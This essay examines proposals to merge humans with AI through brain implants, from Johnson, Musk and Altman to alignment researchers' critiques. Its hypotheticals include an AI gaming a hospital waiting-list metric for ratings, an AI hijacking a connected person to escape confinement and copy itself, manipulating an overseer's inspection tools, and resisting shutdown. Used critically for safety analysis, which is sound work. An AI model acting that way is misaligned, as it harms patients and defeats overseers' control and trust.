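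Johnson's interest in longevity was not entirely new. In 2016 he had blamed the decay of the body for holding human intelligence back, and Kernel's website had described the company's mission as longer healthy lives. But his view of who should be in charge did change. Kernel had promised to expand people's authorial power, and five years later Johnson was looking forward to letting an algorithm decide at least what he ate. He might reply that he had chosen the algorithm and could drop it. Still, wanting to demote the conscious mind fits poorly with trying to keep humans in charge of machines.

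### Facebook's typing project

Facebook began work on a brain interface in 2017 without claiming that people were in a race with AI. Regina Dugan, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, ran the division responsible. She wanted to build a system for typing 100 words a minute "straight from your brain" without surgery, according to UploadVR's *Facebook Cancels Head-Mounted BCI Research, Will Focus On Wrist*. She said that even a yes-or-no "brain click" would be transformative, according to SiliconANGLE (2021).

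The company justified the work on grounds of convenience. According to Auganix's *Facebook Reality Labs continues to focus its efforts on EMG-based neural interfaces*, it wanted people wearing virtual- or augmented-reality headsets to communicate as fast as they speak and as discreetly as they type. A hundred words a minute, or about 10 bits per second, is no faster than ordinary speech. That would be fast enough to send a message on a crowded train, but far too slow for Musk's purpose, which required an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

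Facebook ended the project in July 2021. It had also paid for research at the University of California, San Francisco, with a man who had lost his speech after a series of strokes more than 16 years earlier. When he tried to say words, they appeared on a screen. Facebook celebrated the result, but the system needed electrodes in his brain, and the company had no interest in selling implants. Gizmodo reported that Mark Chevillet, a neuroscientist who had worked on the headset, said a consumer version was "still a very long way" off. Facebook turned to a wristband that reads the electrical signals of muscles, and expected to sell it sooner.

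The Economist's *Using thought to control machines* (2018) had already pointed out that people who want to type without their hands can talk to a voice assistant, which is simpler than having an implant. Facebook's headset was meant to be convenient, so it had to be more convenient than its rivals, and the company could drop it when a wristband looked better. Johnson and Musk had told people that humanity's future was at stake, which made their projects much harder to drop, even though the technology was equally far away.

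### Koch's crash programme and Horgan's reply

The idea that people need implants to keep up also had a supporter in academic neuroscience, Christof Koch, chief scientist of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, which had an annual budget of more than $100 million. In October 2017 he told a conference that putting AI chips into the brain's wiring may be the best response to machines that could outpace people, according to GeekWire (2017). Koch's *To Keep Up With AI, We'll Need High-Tech Brains* made the case in The Wall Street Journal that month.

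He argued that devices outside the skull, the route Kernel was about to take, would not be enough, because boosting the brain means listening to and controlling individual neurons, and for now that requires surgery. He called for a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and lasting implants. They might one day let people learn skills "without even trying," turn a vague thought into working computer code, or join several brains into one conscious mind.

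The science writer John Horgan, who had been consulting Koch about the brain for 25 years, replied the following month in *Scientific American* with "Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?" He worried that criminals would hack the implants and that governments would use them to read and control minds. But his main objection was that nobody was close to building them. Putting a skill into a brain would require knowing the neural code, the rules by which patterns of pulses become perceptions, memories and decisions. Neuroscientists had proposed many codes but had not agreed on one. Koch had told Horgan years earlier that the code seems to differ between species and even between hearing and smell, and that there may be no universal principle.

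Horgan's objection is much stronger against writing to the brain than reading from it. The BrainGate patients could move cursors without anyone knowing the code, partly because they could see the cursor and correct it. Teaching someone to fly a helicopter by stimulating their neurons offers no similar way to manage without the code. Roeder and colleagues came closest to attempting this, but their patterns were for categories as broad as "animal" and "tool," and they failed more often than they worked.

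### What keeping up would require

Koch and Johnson both said that people must keep up with AI. That could mean competing for jobs, for power or for survival, and an implant would do something different in each case.

Jobs were part of Koch's worry. He had asked Horgan in 2016 what would become of 3.5 million American drivers once their vehicles drove themselves, and doubted that they could all become programmers. An implant would not make a driver necessary in a self-driving taxi. Even if it turned the driver's thoughts into code, an employer would pay for a person with an implant only if that person did better or cheaper work than the AI alone.

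Johnson was more concerned with power. In proto.life's *It's On! The Race to Wire the Brain*, an interview from April 2017, he said that people "don't negotiate" with cows, dogs, chickens or pigs. He argued that the most intelligent species decides which of the others live, and that humans were now creating something that might be more intelligent than they are. His argument resembles Musk's house cat comparison. Yet pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, and people treat them far worse. How the stronger party treats the weaker one depends a great deal on what the stronger party wants, even if the weaker one becomes a little cleverer.

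The same gap appears when survival is at stake. Koch gave Horgan the example of a stock-picking program that provokes countries into war because it holds shares in arms manufacturers. The program is only maximising its return, not trying to rule anyone. Cleverer people might notice sooner and switch it off, which would help a lot, but the program would still have the wrong goal.

To keep up with AI, people would also have to match its rate of improvement. Johnson recognised this when he told proto.life that people should increase "the velocity of our own improvement." Otherwise, he said, they might reach 2027 with incredibly intelligent machines and be falling further behind. If AI doubled in capability every year, as Kurzweil assumed for information technology, a single implant that made people eight times more capable would only delay their falling behind by three years. Johnson had ten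 years in mind, and the implant companies he knew had needed fifteen to bring one device to patients. That was a good reason for him to abandon implants, but it was also a reason to doubt that they could keep people competitive with AI.

Johnson's case for enhancement in 2016 and 2017 was a vague hedge, not a solution, because he never claimed that enhancement would make AI safe. When proto.life asked what would happen if people fell behind, he said, "we don't know." He avoided the question partly because he thought that stories shape what engineers build, and that people who hear only that AI is coming to get them may build something worse. "I'm not suggesting that AI is coming to get us," he said. In Martin Ford's interview book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he called AI "the best thing since sliced bread" and said that people would need its help to understand their own brains.

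Johnson also had a reason for enhancement that didn't depend on AI, which mostly made his older ambition urgent. He told proto.life that people cooperate badly on climate change because they care too much about the present, and he wondered whether they could fix this by rewriting their own neural code.

In 2016 Johnson had wanted to keep humans front and centre, but by 2021 his ambition had moved closer to succession. When Fridman asked whether he worried that AI might destroy civilisation, Johnson called fear a "knee jerk reaction" to anything unfamiliar. He thought people were neglecting the chance to evolve into forms of consciousness that would be "totally unrecognizable to us today," and he wanted this to be the defining aspiration of all intelligent life on Earth.

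## Sam Altman's essay "The Merge", 2017

In December 2017, Sam Altman published an essay of about 600 words called "The Merge." He was running Y Combinator and co-chairing OpenAI with Musk at the time, but unlike Musk and Johnson, he was not building a brain device. He argued that merging with machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for, and that it had already begun. Less than three years earlier, he had mentioned merging only briefly, as something people could leave for later.

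### What Altman feared and proposed in 2015

In February 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman explained why people should fear superintelligence, which he called superhuman machine intelligence. He thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than malice, because it could use their resources for some other goal. He compared this to washing our hands. People bear no ill will towards the bacteria, but "we don't want them to get in the way of our plans."

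Altman thought that somebody would probably give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing eventually, and that even if nobody did, survival would help a program achieve many other goals. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He wrote that if a fitter species displaced humans, evolution would in a sense be working as designed, but that as a human "programmed to survive and reproduce," he felt people should fight being displaced.

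The second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, followed in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In it, Altman called on all governments to regulate the technology and monitor what companies could do. Past a certain point, regulators might require developers to keep their work on computers cut off from outside networks and to have a human approve each step by which a program improved itself. He wrote that the first superintelligence should have rules against harming humanity, and should detect rival projects but not act against them. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine, and asked for a lot of research funding.

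Merging appears in the last of Altman's five proposals. He wanted a longer-term plan for living safely and happily with superintelligence, and he thought the most optimistic version was some form of "the human/machine merge." He added, "We don't have to figure this out today." He meant regulation to get people through the dangerous period, and merging was one idea of how they might live afterwards, so it was neither a solution nor a hedge. He also wondered whether people could make superintelligence "a descendent of humanity," which hints at the idea of AI succeeding humans.

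*Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that Altman told a conference in June 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research if he were President Obama. In December, he and Musk launched OpenAI, whose website said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills," as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). That phrase described a close union of people and software but did not mention surgery.

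### From an afterthought to the best scenario

By October 2016, when Tad Friend profiled him in The New Yorker, Altman was talking about merging in much more urgent terms. He told Friend that "we need to level up humans," because their descendants would either conquer the galaxy or end consciousness in the universe forever (Torres, 2026, *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, The Nation). Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* also quotes the interview. "The merge has begun," Altman said, "and a merge is our best scenario." He said any future without one would involve conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us." In the most extreme version of the merge, people would upload their brains to the cloud, which he said he would love.

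In 2015 Altman had mainly worried about a machine that didn't care about people, but now he described AI as a rival. In the same profile, according to SFist (2016), he told some startup founders that he prepared for disasters, including "A.I. that attacks us," with guns, gold, antibiotics and a piece of land in Big Sur.

Altman's remark about enslavement is the closest he came in 2016 to calling merger a solution, since he recommended merging as the way to avoid the conflict. But he said only that there will be conflict without a merge, which doesn't imply that merging would prevent it. The line about descendants who conquer the galaxy is about succession, because the future it describes belongs to those descendants.

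Altman repeated the argument in London in March 2017, the week news of Neuralink broke. He said that if humans and AIs both want to be the dominant species, it's "a recipe for conflict every time." According to MIT Technology Review's *The AI mind merge vision that Silicon Valley won't give up*, he thought people could merge by putting electrodes in their brains, by uploading themselves, or by each having a "little chatbot that becomes an extension of their world." He had no strong preference among these, provided the result was "one thing" and "not us versus AI."

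### The argument of the essay

In *The Merge*, Altman argued that humans and machines had started merging a few years earlier, and that the change was hard to notice because it was gradual. He therefore disagreed with the popular Silicon Valley habit of guessing the year the merge would happen, usually somewhere between 2025 and 2075. As evidence that it had begun, he wrote that phones directed what people did, social media determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He called this phase "co-evolution," in which AI changes people and people then improve the AI.

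Altman thought superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were inevitable unless humanity destroyed itself first, because he believed science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. He thought people doubted this out of vanity, since they like to think human intelligence is unique. A superhuman AI, he wrote, might find the difference between humans and bonobos "barely worth discussing."

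But the word "eventually" ignores the order of events. Physics probably allows both superhuman AI and excellent brain implants, but the implants won't help if the AI comes thirty years earlier. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, by a writer sympathetic to Altman, gives a more practical reason to expect AI to arrive, though it depends on politics, which can change. The limits needed to prevent AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, so people will probably take their chances.

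Altman expected the merge to come sooner than most people thought. Computer hardware was improving exponentially and the number of people working on AI was growing exponentially, and "double exponential functions get away from you fast." His mathematics was a little off. Two exponentials multiplied together make only a faster exponential. If computing power and the number of researchers each double every two years, then after *t* years their product has grown by a factor of

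$$2^{t/2} \times 2^{t/2} = 2^{t}$$

so it doubles every year. A true double exponential, such as $2^{2^t}$, requires the doubling itself to keep getting quicker. That could happen if AI designed better chips, which ran better AI, which designed better chips again. Altman described this loop earlier in the essay, and it supports his urgency better than the growing number of researchers does.

In the essay's most quoted lines, near the end, Altman wrote, "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." He said people could either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then dwindle into a side branch of the evolutionary tree, or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on and hands control to it, after which the bootloader is no longer needed.

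Altman ended by asking the world to take the subject more seriously, since worldwide coordination is slow and "we need it for this." He didn't say what governments should coordinate on, although he had given them five proposals in 2015. By 2017 he believed nobody could stop superhuman AI, so coordination would presumably have to affect its pace or the kind of merge people got.

### Does AI have to want dominance?

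Altman's main reason for merging was that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so it is better for them to become one team. Two species that both wanted dominance probably would come into conflict, but Altman gave no reason in the essay to think that an AI would want it. Evolution gave many animals a drive to compete for rank, whereas an AI gets its goals from the people who train it, who may instill them by accident, and plenty of goals have nothing to do with rank.

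Altman himself has since criticised this way of thinking. In remarks quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), he said that asking whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) would treat humans like ants is "sort of anthropomorphizing" it. He called it an enormously capable tool that might have no intentions and still cause side effects nobody understands, which is why people must align it with human values. If AI is a tool, it isn't competing with humans to be the dominant species, and people don't enslave it by using it.

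However, an AI could be dangerous without wishing to dominate, like the machine in Altman's hand-washing comparison. In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom says he worries that AI would pursue, "very competently," some objective other than the one people really want, not that it would resent humans for enslaving it. If that objective takes a great deal of land and energy, people and the AI will still want the same things, even if the AI has no interest in its status.

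Altman could therefore repair his argument by saying that an AI will seek resources whatever its goal is. This makes the danger more believable, but it weakens the case for merging, because if the conflict comes from the AI's goal, the obvious remedy is to give it a better one. Human wars show that belonging to the same species isn't enough to prevent conflict.

Altman wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else." Merging with an AI would be bad unless it cared about everyone's well-being, and an AI that did care would be much safer whether or not anyone merged with it. Getting an AI to care is a large part of the alignment problem, which the essay never mentions.

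Altman might reply that people and AI would come to care about each other by merging. People often grow fond of those they live and work with, but they evolved to form such bonds, and somebody would have to design an AI to do the same. The blogger Alex Hudson, who responded to the essay on 7 December 2017, noticed that Altman was assuming "the machines will want to bring us with them." Altman's remark about bonobos makes this harder to assume, because people have never shown any interest in merging with bonobos.

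### Electrodes, uploading and chatbots

"We could plug electrodes into our brains," Altman wrote, "or we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot." It is hard to see how both could be the same kind of merge. An implant might make a person and an AI one thing, if Musk was right about bandwidth, and uploading might do so more thoroughly, since the person would become software as well. But a chatbot that someone befriends would still be separate from them. Truthdig objects that becoming best buddies with an AI "doesn't sound like a true merge."

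Altman seems to have combined the hope that people and AI would become one thing with the hope that they would share the same goals. The first doesn't guarantee the second, since an electrode could connect someone to a system with different goals. A chatbot could also share its user's goals entirely and remain separate, if its makers managed to train it that way. The chatbot version of the merge therefore gives up the usual reason to think a merge would be safe, which is that AI would stop being a separate agent. It could still offer some protection, since people with good advisers might cope better with whatever happens.

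The loose definition also made it easy for Altman to say that the merge had begun. By 2017 people had begun to rely heavily on phones and search engines, but nobody had uploaded a brain, and Neuralink was less than two years old. Hudson replied that using a tool, or deferring to one, isn't merging with it. Many adults trust a calculator with sums they can't do by hand, and if using tools counted as merging, the definition would also cover crows, which use tools.

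Torres, who opposes the merge, thinks that dependence on AI counts as merging. Torres asked a class of 350 university students to raise their hands if they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment, and two-thirds did. Torres argues that students who hand over their critical thinking are merging with AI in a small way, because suddenly losing the AI might feel like a serious but reversible form of brain damage. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that a merge can leave the human half weaker, so it doesn't support Altman's claim that a merge is the best case.

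Hudson suggested looking for a different sign, technical progress without human involvement. His examples were AI discovering new materials and software optimizing itself, though he noted that AI "hasn't had much to say about writing software yet." It now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. This shows how fast AI has improved, but it isn't good evidence of a merge, because a machine that can make progress without people is closer to the rival Altman feared than to the teammate he wanted.

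### Merging or losing control?

Altman's account of the early merge was almost entirely a complaint. He wrote that "our phones control us," that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do, and that he had been "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to fight it. In a footnote he compared "attention hacking" to the spread of sugar in people's diets. He said he was angry and unhappy more often, and did less about it because he was chasing likes and outrage instead. He added that his friends' young children didn't even know an attention span was something they should miss.

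These are strange things to find in the first stage of a best-case scenario. As Altman said, the algorithms optimize for whatever their creators tell them to. A social media company usually wants to hold its users' attention, even though a user may only want to see a few photographs and go to bed. The software is on a phone that users carry all day, and it has a great deal of data about them. This closeness helps the company hold their attention, and a brain implant running the same software would be even closer.

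One way to tell merging from losing control is to ask whether a person's goal prevails when it conflicts with what the technology was designed to do. A person's hand normally goes where they want it to, but Altman had to struggle to put his phone down. People also struggle with their appetites, and Musk would say that the limbic system is still part of them. But hunger evolved because it kept people alive, while companies designed the feeds to keep people looking at them. By this test, the phones and feeds of 2017 look much more like a loss of control than a merger, at least for people who used them as Altman did.

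Perhaps Altman would agree. He wrote of finding a "successful" merge, which implies that some merges fail, and he may have seen social media feeds as a bad start that people could correct. The essay makes more sense read this way. But merging would then protect people only if it were successful, and the only standard he gave for success was that all the members of the team should care about one another.

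Altman later sounded more relaxed about people relying on software, at least his own company's. According to PC Gamer, he said that young people "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT," and thought this was cool. The magazine's writer worried that children might rely on a chatbot for every decision. Asking for advice leaves people freer than scrolling through a feed, since they choose the question and can ignore the answer. But people also choose what to type into a search engine, and Altman had said in 2017 that search engines decide what we think.

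### How Altman's reasons differed from Musk's

Musk wanted a faster connection because he thought slow communication kept people and AI apart. Altman's essay didn't mention bandwidth. He thought the problem was rivalry between people and AI, so anything that put them on the same team would be enough.

Musk and Altman also imagined different roles for the AI. Musk wanted people to stay in charge and the AI to carry out what they wanted. He told Wait But Why that if AI is linked to the will of a large number of humans, the outcome would be one that a large number of humans desired. Altman thought of the AI as a member of the team, and its well-being apparently counted too. He hoped that nobody would need to be in charge, and told The New Yorker that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us," presenting both as outcomes to avoid.

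This may be why Altman's essay doesn't mention monopoly, which worried Musk at least as much as rogue machines did. Altman wrote about humans as one side and AI as the other, but his own example of the feeds involves a third party, the companies that choose what the algorithms optimize. Even if people got along well with their chatbots, whoever owned the chatbots could still have great power over them.

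Musk had used the bootloader image before Altman. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was increasingly probable (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). Musk saw this as a bad ending. Altman rejected it too, but he introduced it by saying that people would design their own descendants, and he seems to have expected this whether or not they merged. The passage therefore supports the mild form of succession Vinge had hoped for, in which people have a part in whatever comes after them. Critics have since read it much more harshly.

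The two-species passage is closer to a solution, because a conflict between two sides should end if they really become one. But Altman called a merge only "probably our best-case scenario," and he didn't estimate how likely that scenario was or say who should build the merge. Musk's version required an implant that didn't exist, while a chatbot was enough for Altman's. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later.

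## Would merging with AI make it safe?

Musk and Altman both hoped that an AI joined closely enough to people would stop being a danger to them. Few AI safety researchers agreed. Robert Long, in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), called merging "quite unpopular" among them as a strategy, and said he wasn't sure what merging would look like. Their replies appear in a few pages of books and some essays on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where researchers and amateurs argue about AI. Most of the replies start from a doubt about whether a fast connection, which lets a person and an AI exchange more information, would also change the AI's goals.

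### Does a faster link give shared goals?

Strad, a recent graduate working in technology, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about losing sleep over superintelligence and finding some comfort in the idea of merging. Strad reasoned that if AI were part of people, its motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours," more firmly than if somebody programmed them in. Strad called this an intuition and asked whether a connection to a superintelligence would give a person full control of it.

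Suppose a hospital manager with a brain implant asks an AI for a plan to cut waiting times. The AI's developers trained it by rewarding plans that users rated highly, so it pursues high ratings and tries to shorten waits only to get them. At a keyboard, the manager would need ten minutes to describe the problem and longer to read the answer. With the implant, her request carries everything she knows about the hospital, and the plan arrives in a second and feels like her own idea. But the AI still designed the plan to get a high rating. It might shorten the waiting list by dropping patients who have stopped answering letters, which would make the monthly figures look good.

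The implant would help if the AI shared her goals and simply didn't know which clinics worried her most, because a fuller request would get her a better plan. But her AI has different goals, and more information about her wouldn't fix that, just as a con artist can understand a victim perfectly and still intend to cheat them.

The link could even make her position worse. People check an adviser's memo more carefully than their own thoughts. An AI that seeks her approval could also use the link to learn what produces it, and if the link carries signals into her brain, the AI might learn to produce that approval directly. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) described a cruder version of this on social media, where algorithms influence users through an ordinary screen. An algorithm that maximises clicks can do better by changing its users' preferences, so that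 they become more predictable, than by learning what they already like.

Connecting an AI to a brain, then, doesn't change what developers trained the AI to pursue. The most thorough forum essay on the subject, *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021) by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, reached much the same view. niplav, who claimed no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, argued that merging is "just faster interaction." A person can already use a keyboard to rate an AI's answers or inspect its workings. If nobody knows how to align an AI by interacting with it, interacting faster won't make it much safer. niplav also thought Musk's comparison with the limbic system was poor, because the limbic system isn't a cleverer optimiser than the cortex with different goals of its own.

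A misaligned AI might even have a reason to get rid of its human half, if the person can overrule it and it is trying to achieve its goal as fully as possible. niplav assumed that the AI would be a strict maximiser of this kind, partly for lack of a good mathematical description of anything else, but real systems may be less single-minded. A supporter of merging could also say that enough extra speed might change the relationship in kind. niplav allowed that differences in quantity can have this effect, but nobody had explained how extra speed would do so. niplav found it worrying that a whole company rested on a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success."

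The researcher Carl Shulman, in a remark quoted beneath niplav's essay, thought the plan was circular. Linking people to an AI is supposed to produce an aligned AI, but the plan requires one that is already aligned, which makes the link unnecessary. Russell saw the same problem with companies' promises of "human–AI teams" instead of replacement. He thought such teams were a desirable goal, but a team fails if its members have conflicting objectives, so the promise only shows why alignment is needed. His point also applies to Altman's "one team."

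### Starting with a human mind

Merging is more likely to result in human goals if there is no separate AI to begin with. Bostrom considered this possibility in *Superintelligence* under the name "augmentation," one of four ways he listed of giving a superintelligence good motives. The philosopher John Danaher explained all four in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). The other three methods require engineers to build good motives into a machine by writing down rules, keeping its ambitions small, or giving it a procedure for working out what people would want. Augmentation starts with a person or group whose motives are already acceptable and raises their intelligence. The goals are human because the mind was human at the start, regardless of the speed of any connection.

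Danaher still found this unsatisfactory. Enhancement may exaggerate a person's flaws, so it matters a great deal whether the first candidate is Florence Nightingale or Hitler. The process might also corrupt someone who began with good motives. A superintelligent person could reason their way to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, and conclude that human extinction would be best. These risks are serious, but every other route to superintelligence also has risks, and people have long experience of human minds. niplav judged superintelligent humans to be dangerous, "although less so" than superintelligent machines.

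Whether an implant would count as augmentation depends on what it adds. A 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy describes two cases. A prosthesis built on the same plan as the brain, and gradually growing together with it, might leave a person's values roughly as they were. Connecting the brain to very different programs could change how the original brain worked and lead the person to adopt "cyborg values" instead. The first case is probably the best version of merger as a solution, but Musk's AI layer was to run in the cloud, on systems that somebody else had trained, which is much closer to the second.

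Bostrom also doubted that implants would make anyone superintelligent. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and in one study Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency and memory. A sick person may accept those risks, but a healthy one would want a large benefit in return, and Bostrom thought people could get most of the benefits by using a computer in the normal way. The eye already takes in nearly ten million bits per second, and much of the brain is specialised for making sense of them. Sending in more would help little unless the rest of the brain could keep up, and a device that upgraded nearly all of the brain would itself be a human-level AI, which Bostrom saw no need to put inside a skull.

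Musk would answer that the bottleneck is output, which is far slower than the eye. Output is slower, but it isn't always what slows people down. Someone who types 100 words a minute could type a 40,000-word novel in less than seven hours, but writing one takes months because the author has to think of it. Musk's "consensual telepathy" faces a different obstacle, which *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, also covers. Each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for sending them. An AI might learn to translate between two people, but it would then be choosing what each understood the other to mean.

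niplav pointed out that this chapter of Bostrom's is about whether implants could produce a superintelligence, and that it doesn't discuss whether the result would be aligned. It is a reason to expect that augmentation by implant won't get far enough to matter.

### Teaching an AI from brain signals

An implant could change an AI's goals if developers used the implant's signals to train the AI. This is the best defence of brain interfaces as a safety measure, and it fits well with Russell's own proposal for alignment. Russell wanted machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. But people's choices are imperfect evidence of their preferences, since someone who orders a fourth drink may not want the hangover. Brain signals might be better evidence.

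Long collected several ways to use brain recordings, mostly from conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A person answering questions at a computer for half an hour produces a few pages of text, but recording their brain activity as well would produce far more data. Developers could train a model to imitate some of that activity along with the person's sentences. Developers often worry that a model will find the right words in some inhuman way, and this training might push it towards thinking about the words as a person does. They could also replace a rater's yes or no with more detailed feedback. One reader suggested that a recording might provide separate scores for approval, embarrassment, disgust and amusement, which hardly anyone could give by introspection.

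In the hospital case, this might help. The manager approved the plan, but a recording could have shown that she felt uneasy about the missing patients. Developers could then have given the AI a somewhat better goal by training it on that unease as well as on her rating.

Brain recordings would still be an imperfect measure of what people want. Somebody has to work out what the signals mean, probably by comparing them with what people report, which brings back some of the errors the recordings were supposed to avoid. Long thought it was an open question whether the recordings would work better than asking people for a score from one to ten. Researchers he spoke to knew of nobody using even cheaper alternatives, such as heart rate or pupil size, partly because there was still so much to learn from text. niplav doubted that the brain stores a person's ultimate values separately from their plans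 and habits. A feeling of approval is also just another measurable stand-in for what people want, and an AI rewarded for producing that feeling will look for ways to do so, including ways that don't benefit the person.

Another, less obvious difficulty is that studying someone's brain will make a machine more certain of what they want. Russell's machine lets people switch it off because it is unsure what they want, and it treats their reaching for the switch as evidence that it has made a mistake. More certainty does no harm if the machine has understood the person correctly, but a machine that is confident and wrong has less reason to let them switch it off.

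The other argument that merging would make AI safer is that people could supervise it better. niplav suggested that a connected person might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice if it was trying to hide something. Or people could do the long-term planning, where a misaligned goal would cause the most damage, and leave short tasks to the AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that a future implant could let people share an AI's understanding completely. People could then reject plans that they now approve without understanding. This would help most while AI was not much more capable than its supervisors. After that, the human would be the slowest part of the pair, and a company that left the human out would have a faster product.

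Long rightly distinguished this use of brain interfaces from merging. Developers could record brain activity from a few thousand volunteers and use it to train an AI that everyone else could run on an ordinary laptop. If this worked, it would make AI safer without anyone merging with it.

### A link that works in both directions

Teaching an AI from brain signals requires a device that reads the brain, but merging requires one that also writes to it, which raises the security objection. AI developers have often hoped to keep a dangerous system confined to computers, with no laboratory or factory under its control. niplav argued that connecting it to someone's nervous system would end this confinement, because the AI might take control of the person and use them to start copies of itself on larger computers. People have had a lot of practice resisting manipulation through speech, but nothing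 in their history prepared them for a direct attack on their neurons. A reply in *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* also objected to giving unaligned AI systems access to a person's neural state.

No current implant could do anything like this, and even the memory stimulation that Roeder and colleagues tried usually had no significant effect. But the risk grows as the link improves. Engineers could limit the device to a few bits and a small region of the brain, but niplav noted that this would also make it less useful. A connection good enough to make the AI feel like part of the person, as Musk wanted, would have to be able to change what the person thinks.

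A device that only reads from the brain avoids most of this danger, although the AI would still learn about human psychology from it. niplav thought that even then an AI might influence a person who was inspecting it. If it knew which tools they used, it could alter itself so that the tools displayed something moving or misleading, such as apparent evidence that it was suffering. That could also happen to someone using an ordinary monitor, so it is hardly an argument against implants in particular. The security objection is therefore much weaker against reading from the brain than against merging.

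People could also intrude through brain implants. Horgan worried in 2017 about criminals and governments doing so, and niplav cited a 2020 essay on brain interfaces as a tool for a worldwide totalitarian state that nobody could overthrow. An aligned AI would not remove that danger if the wrong people controlled the implants.

### What if separate AI arrives first?

All these plans need the implant to be ready in time. Danaher noted that augmentation doesn't help if engineers reach superintelligence by building an AI, because the first superintelligence then won't have started out as a person. Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, thought that people would probably gain little from brain enhancement before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, and that enhancement would not let them keep up with AGI for "more than a few weeks or months" afterwards. AI research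 would keep improving the machine part of any cyborg while the human part stayed much the same, until the cyborg was basically an AI system.

The arithmetic supports him unless AI improves slowly. As with Johnson's plan, a fixed gain lasts only until AI catches up, a point niplav made too. If an implant multiplies a person's abilities by *k*, and AI doubles in capability every *T* years, the implant buys

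$$T \times \log_2 k \text{ years}$$

Even a millionfold improvement is only about 20 doublings, which would take AI 20 years if it doubled every year, or 20 months if it doubled every month. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

Shulman did see one way enhancement could help. Smarter people might make better decisions early on, above all in aligning the first AGI, and they wouldn't need to stay competitive after that. AE Studio, a software consultancy, began with a similar idea. It planned to spend its profits on brain interfaces that would greatly enhance human agency. By 2023, the company was calling this its "initial" theory and had an agenda for alignment research (Berg, 2023, *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*).

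Researchers who make AI more powerful would want implants that make people cleverer as much as those who make it safe. The two effects might cancel out, niplav thought, unless the implants also made people wiser or went only to the safety researchers. Money spent on implants also can't be spent on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, which niplav considered a better investment. One contributor to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* disagreed, because brain interfaces mostly draw on different funders and experts. The same contributor thought the next generation of devices was promising but might arrive too late. In the end, niplav rated research on brain interfaces about one and a half times as valuable for alignment as before, but still preferred interpretability.

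The evidence since then favours Shulman. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which is the kind of self-improvement he had in mind. Meanwhile, even the man with ALS in the 2026 implant study communicated more slowly than people ordinarily speak.

If Shulman is right about the order of events, merging may still be possible later. He expected an advanced AGI to quickly develop technologies such as whole-brain emulation, a form of mind uploading, so people with an aligned AI could ask it for these technologies. Altman had suggested roughly the same order in 2015, with merging as something to work out after the dangerous period.

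### What people would be giving up

Kurzweil's assurance that AI "will be us" also depends on people surviving the merger. The philosopher Susan Schneider questioned whether they would in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, part of which Nautilus published as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. If people are essentially their brains and bodies, replacing the brain with silicon kills them. If they are essentially their memories and mental organisation, they could in principle survive in another material. Kurzweil took the second view. He compared himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern lasts for years, although the water is always new.

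Schneider tested this view with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but Jake is still lying in the scanner with his tumour. He and the android both have his pattern, so if having the pattern were enough to be Jake, both would be Jake. Schneider argued that only one can be. She considered adding a rule that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Under that rule, the man in the scanner is Jake, but nobody can survive by uploading.

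This is a strong objection to uploading but a much weaker one to implants, because someone who receives chips one at a time leaves no duplicate behind and follows a single path. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) asked about a person who adds a chip for memory, then one for the internet, then another and another: "At what point will you even be you?" A defender of merging could answer that people change enormously between the ages of six and sixty without dying. Schneider worried that nobody knows where the limit lies, so a person might cross it without noticing. In a newspaper article reported in Futurism's *Scientist*, she warned that merging could amount to "suicide for the human mind."

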